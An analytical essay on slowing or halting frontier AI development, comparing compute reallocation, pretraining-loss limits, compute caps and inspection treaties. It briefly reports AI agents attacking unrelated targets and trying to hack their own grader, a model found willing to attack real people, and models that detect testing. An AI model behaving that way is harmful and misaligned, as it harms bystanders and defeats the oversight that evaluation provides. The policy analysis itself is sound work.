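Other proposals would slow development without stopping it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to move computing power out of capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, serving customers takes 51%, and the remaining 29% goes to safety work and everything else. Companies would log every job, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen offer criteria for what counts as capability research and think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding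 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a measure of how the company divides its computing power.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress but explicitly not for a halt to training. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit, based on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to act as an assistant. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI Shares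 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Safety work that could continue | Who decides in mixed cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | Frontier capability research and large training runs | Work on existing models, under monitoring where it resembles banned research | An international inspection body |
| Dean and Larsen | The share of computing power for capability research | Most safety work, including work on new models | Companies, with auditors checking |
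| Amodei | The speed at which models improve | Most safety work, including work on new models | Companies and governments, with embedded evaluators |
| Pachocki | Pretraining beyond an agreed loss | Work on any model within the limit | Each company |

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Embedded evaluators would partly answer this objection if they were free to publish unwelcome findings.

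### Research that serves both safety and capability

Mechanistic interpretability would probably be the easiest of the mixed cases to permit, because researchers can examine a finished model's internals without training a stronger one. Their findings could, however, lead to more efficient designs, as a few already have. Inspectors could allow the experiments but hold back publication. The laboratory could then correct a fault in its own model, but developers whose models had the same fault would never hear about it. The engineers at Karachi similarly lacked what Canadian operators had already learned about sagging fuel channels.

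Training from human feedback is harder to separate from capability. After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and developers reward good results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A halt that banned this stage would prevent developers from teaching older models to respect boundaries, but allowing all of it would let capability keep rising.

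Scher lists outside tests for unexplained gains in capability, which suggests a compromise in which inspectors approve the training exercises in advance, then compare the model's abilities before and after. Inspectors would have to tolerate small gains, because a model that follows instructions better will also finish more ordinary tasks. They would also need tests that work on models that can tell when they are being tested, and Scher thinks the field lacks these.

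Automated safety research is the most difficult case. An AI agent that can design and run experiments on alignment can do much the same for capability. Scher considers several ways to keep AI from doing banned research:

- Governments could prevent companies from training models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data.
- They could allow chips to run only approved models.
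- They could scan what people ask models to do and block banned research.

The first measure would rule out all more capable agents, including those for safety research. The second could be worse than a freeze, because safety researchers might lose agents they already use if inspectors left those models off the approved list. Scanning requests would do the least harm to safety work, but users could disguise capability research, and scans would miss requests run on unmonitored chips.

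### The case that a halt would do harm

Some failures appear only in models capable enough to commit them. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. One of the failures that worry Amodei most occurred in 2026, in an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them, which nobody could have studied in a chatbot from 2023.

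But Amodei no longer thinks this argument holds, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology could bring great benefits.

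Both positions suit Anthropic's business. A leading company would lose a lot of revenue from a halt but could gain from a slowdown that preserved its lead. The claim about current models deserves more trust than the rest, because outsiders can check it. Researchers have already learned a good deal from tests of sandbox escapes and monitoring on models that a freeze would leave in place.

Stronger models can also help with the research itself. *Against racing to AGI* opposes racing but acknowledges that this argument has merit. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on AI to improve human oversight. A halt would limit safety teams to the help today's models can give, though the teams could use that help for longer.

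Safety research might also lose staff and money. Safety teams inside AI companies depend on their employers for salaries, computing power and access to the newest models. Scher expects investment in the restricted areas to shrink, and safety teams would probably bear some of the loss. But companies could still earn money from existing models, and rapid growth doesn't guarantee that safety teams get their share. *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to its team for aligning future superintelligent AI. The company disbanded that team in 2024.

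The last worry is that less careful developers would continue. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once it became illegal. If progress were proportional to effort, ten years of a halt would bring only as much progress as five weeks to a year does now. But the people making that progress would be breaking the law, so they couldn't invite outside reviewers or report accidents.

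Inspectors would also struggle to find secret research projects. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced Nvidia chips. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas. But it would need far fewer skilled people once AI could do most of the research. A halt that bound only some countries would be riskier still, because a trailing rival who can catch up has a reason to cut back on safety.

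### More research time at each level

The case that slower progress helps safety starts from Carlsmith's model, in which deployment is safe only while developers can safely handle more capability than they have reached. *Against racing to AGI* adds that much safety research is of little use without the ability to hold capability back. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but this doesn't help if the developer will release it anyway. Methods for controlling an untrustworthy model work only up to some level of capability.

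METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company defines as a doubling of the earlier pace.

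Suppose, in invented units, that capability is now at 100 and developers can safely handle 110. At the fast pace, capability rises by 20 points a year and safety research raises the safe level by 12. The margin of 10 points then shrinks by 8 a year and runs out after 15 months. At the slow pace, capability rises by only 10 points a year, so it takes four years to reach 140 instead of two. The margin at that point is

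margin at 140 = 110 + (years taken × yearly safety progress) − 140

Critics of a slowdown expect it to reduce yearly safety progress as well. The table shows how large that reduction must be to change the result.

| Pace | Yearly safety progress | Safe level when capability reaches 140 | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 12 | 134 | −6 |
| Slow, safety research unaffected | 12 | 158 | +18 |
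| Slow, safety research a quarter slower | 9 | 146 | +6 |
| Slow, safety research half as fast | 6 | 134 | −6 |
| Slow, safety research a third as fast | 4 | 126 | −14 |

Halving the pace of capability progress helps if it cuts yearly safety progress by less than half, and does harm if the cut is larger. For deployment to be safe at 140, safety progress must fall by less than 37.5%.

This greatly weakens two of the arguments against slowing down. Developers moving at half the speed still pass through the same levels of capability, see the same failures and get help from the same models, but they have twice as long to work at each level. Even if every safety advance came immediately from a new model and extra time added nothing, yearly safety progress would only halve along with capability progress, so slowing down would make no difference to safety at each level. A slowdown would do harm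 only if it damaged safety research in some other way, for instance by driving staff away or taking computing power from safety teams.

The effect on safety research therefore depends heavily on what the rule limits. AI agents probably account for most of the recent acceleration in capability, and they may speed up safety research too. A blanket limit on agents might slow both by half and achieve nothing. A rule like Dean and Larsen's, which limits only capability research, could leave safety teams with as much help from agents as before, or more.

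Under a complete halt, capability stays at 100 and researchers can't study more capable models, so they would probably learn less each year. Suppose the halt cuts safety progress to 6 points in the first year, and each later year yields half as much as the one before. After three years, the safe level has risen by 10.5 points to 120.5. If development then resumes at the fast pace, the margin lasts about 31 months instead of 15, a gain of 16 months from a three-year halt. A permanent halt would add only another 1.5 points to the safe level, so in this example a long halt is hard to justify by its benefit to research alone. It could still make sense to someone who thinks that no achievable safe level would be enough, or that governments need the time to write laws.

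### Stored-up computing power

A ban on training large models doesn't stop factories from making chips. If the available computing power triples each year, developers will have 27 times as much after three years. Without a ban, they would have used that growth over several generations of models and could have tested each one. Once a three-year ban ended, a single company could skip those generations and immediately train a model using the increased computing power.

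In the example above, the three-year halt increases the margin from 10 points to 20.5. A jump of 10.5 points when the halt ends would cancel the gain, and a jump of more than 20.5 would immediately make deployment unsafe.

Developers could also underestimate the jump. Some improvements in training methods do little for small models and much more for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers restricted to small runs would have to guess the second figure.

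Companies may also have finished models in reserve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The newest was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A ban on new training would have to specify whether companies could release such models or use them for research.

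These problems are fairly serious for a short ban that leaves chip production and small experiments alone. They are smaller for a treaty like Scher and colleagues', which also restricts chips and research. Governments could also end a halt in steps, letting training runs grow by a fixed factor and requiring new tests before each increase, though politicians who had agreed to end an unpopular halt might not have the patience to end it slowly. Some chips would be serving customers during the halt, and a company would have to take them away from paying users to train a much larger model.

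### Algorithmic progress and compute caps

Limits on computing power are attractive because chips are physical and inspectors can count them. Such limits would also leave most safety research unaffected, since little of it involves training the largest models. Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 make the limits look weaker.

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that rules that apply only above 10²⁶ operations can miss very capable models, and said that this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside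 the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which it expects to affect its own models more than most.

A lower threshold would also go out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in about two years a training run of 10²⁵ operations will achieve what one of 10²⁶ achieves now. A government that wanted to hold capability constant would have to lower its cap every year, until the cap restricted universities and small safety laboratories.

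backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on finding and monitoring large groups of chips. A reply to the post pointed out that "most" models leaves room for the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded 10²⁶. A cap could then still catch the very best models, at least for a while.

Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss is meant to avoid this problem, because loss falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or better algorithms. Loss does seem to reflect the recent acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

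Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
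| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warns that companies might respond to such a limit by pretraining smaller models and using more reinforcement learning, which could make the models less safe. Similarly, Livermore's engineers fitted the Polaris warhead with a mechanical device during the test moratorium because they couldn't test a safer design. Kaplan's warning is only a prediction, but companies have a strong reason to take that route because a more capable model can score lower.

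Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal connects this to Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days before using their strongest new models for AI research. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. These steps slow the use of AI to build better AI and leave safety researchers free to examine the new model in the meantime.

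A cap on computing power spares most safety research, but better algorithms gradually make it ineffective. Scher argues that a lasting halt must also restrict research on algorithms. To enforce that restriction, governments would have to inspect ideas and small experiments, where safety work is hardest to distinguish from capability work.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

No government has halted frontier AI development, but in mid-June 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

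Users lost both models for about two and a half weeks, and some waited longer because Anthropic restored access gradually. Many presumably switched to older Claude models or to a competitor's. Outside researchers testing either model would also have had to stop or switch. Public reports don't include an estimate of how much work they lost. An interruption this short probably delayed most projects without ending them.

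A longer withdrawal could have disrupted safety research much more. The UK AI Security Institute ran its hacking test of Mythos 5 in July, soon after access returned, and discovered that the model would attack real people and organisations. If the controls had lasted all summer and had applied to a foreign government's testers, the institute would have discovered this later or not at all. The withdrawal would also have prevented those particular attacks.

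The withdrawal did lead to one new safeguard. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes how Anthropic worked with regulators on its safety systems and added a filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws. The filter makes misuse harder, but it might also block security researchers who write exploits to test their own defences.

The June controls restricted who could use the models, so outside researchers lost access while Anthropic continued development and released stronger models later in the year. A halt like the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty would instead stop the development of stronger models but keep existing ones in service, so outsiders could continue testing them.
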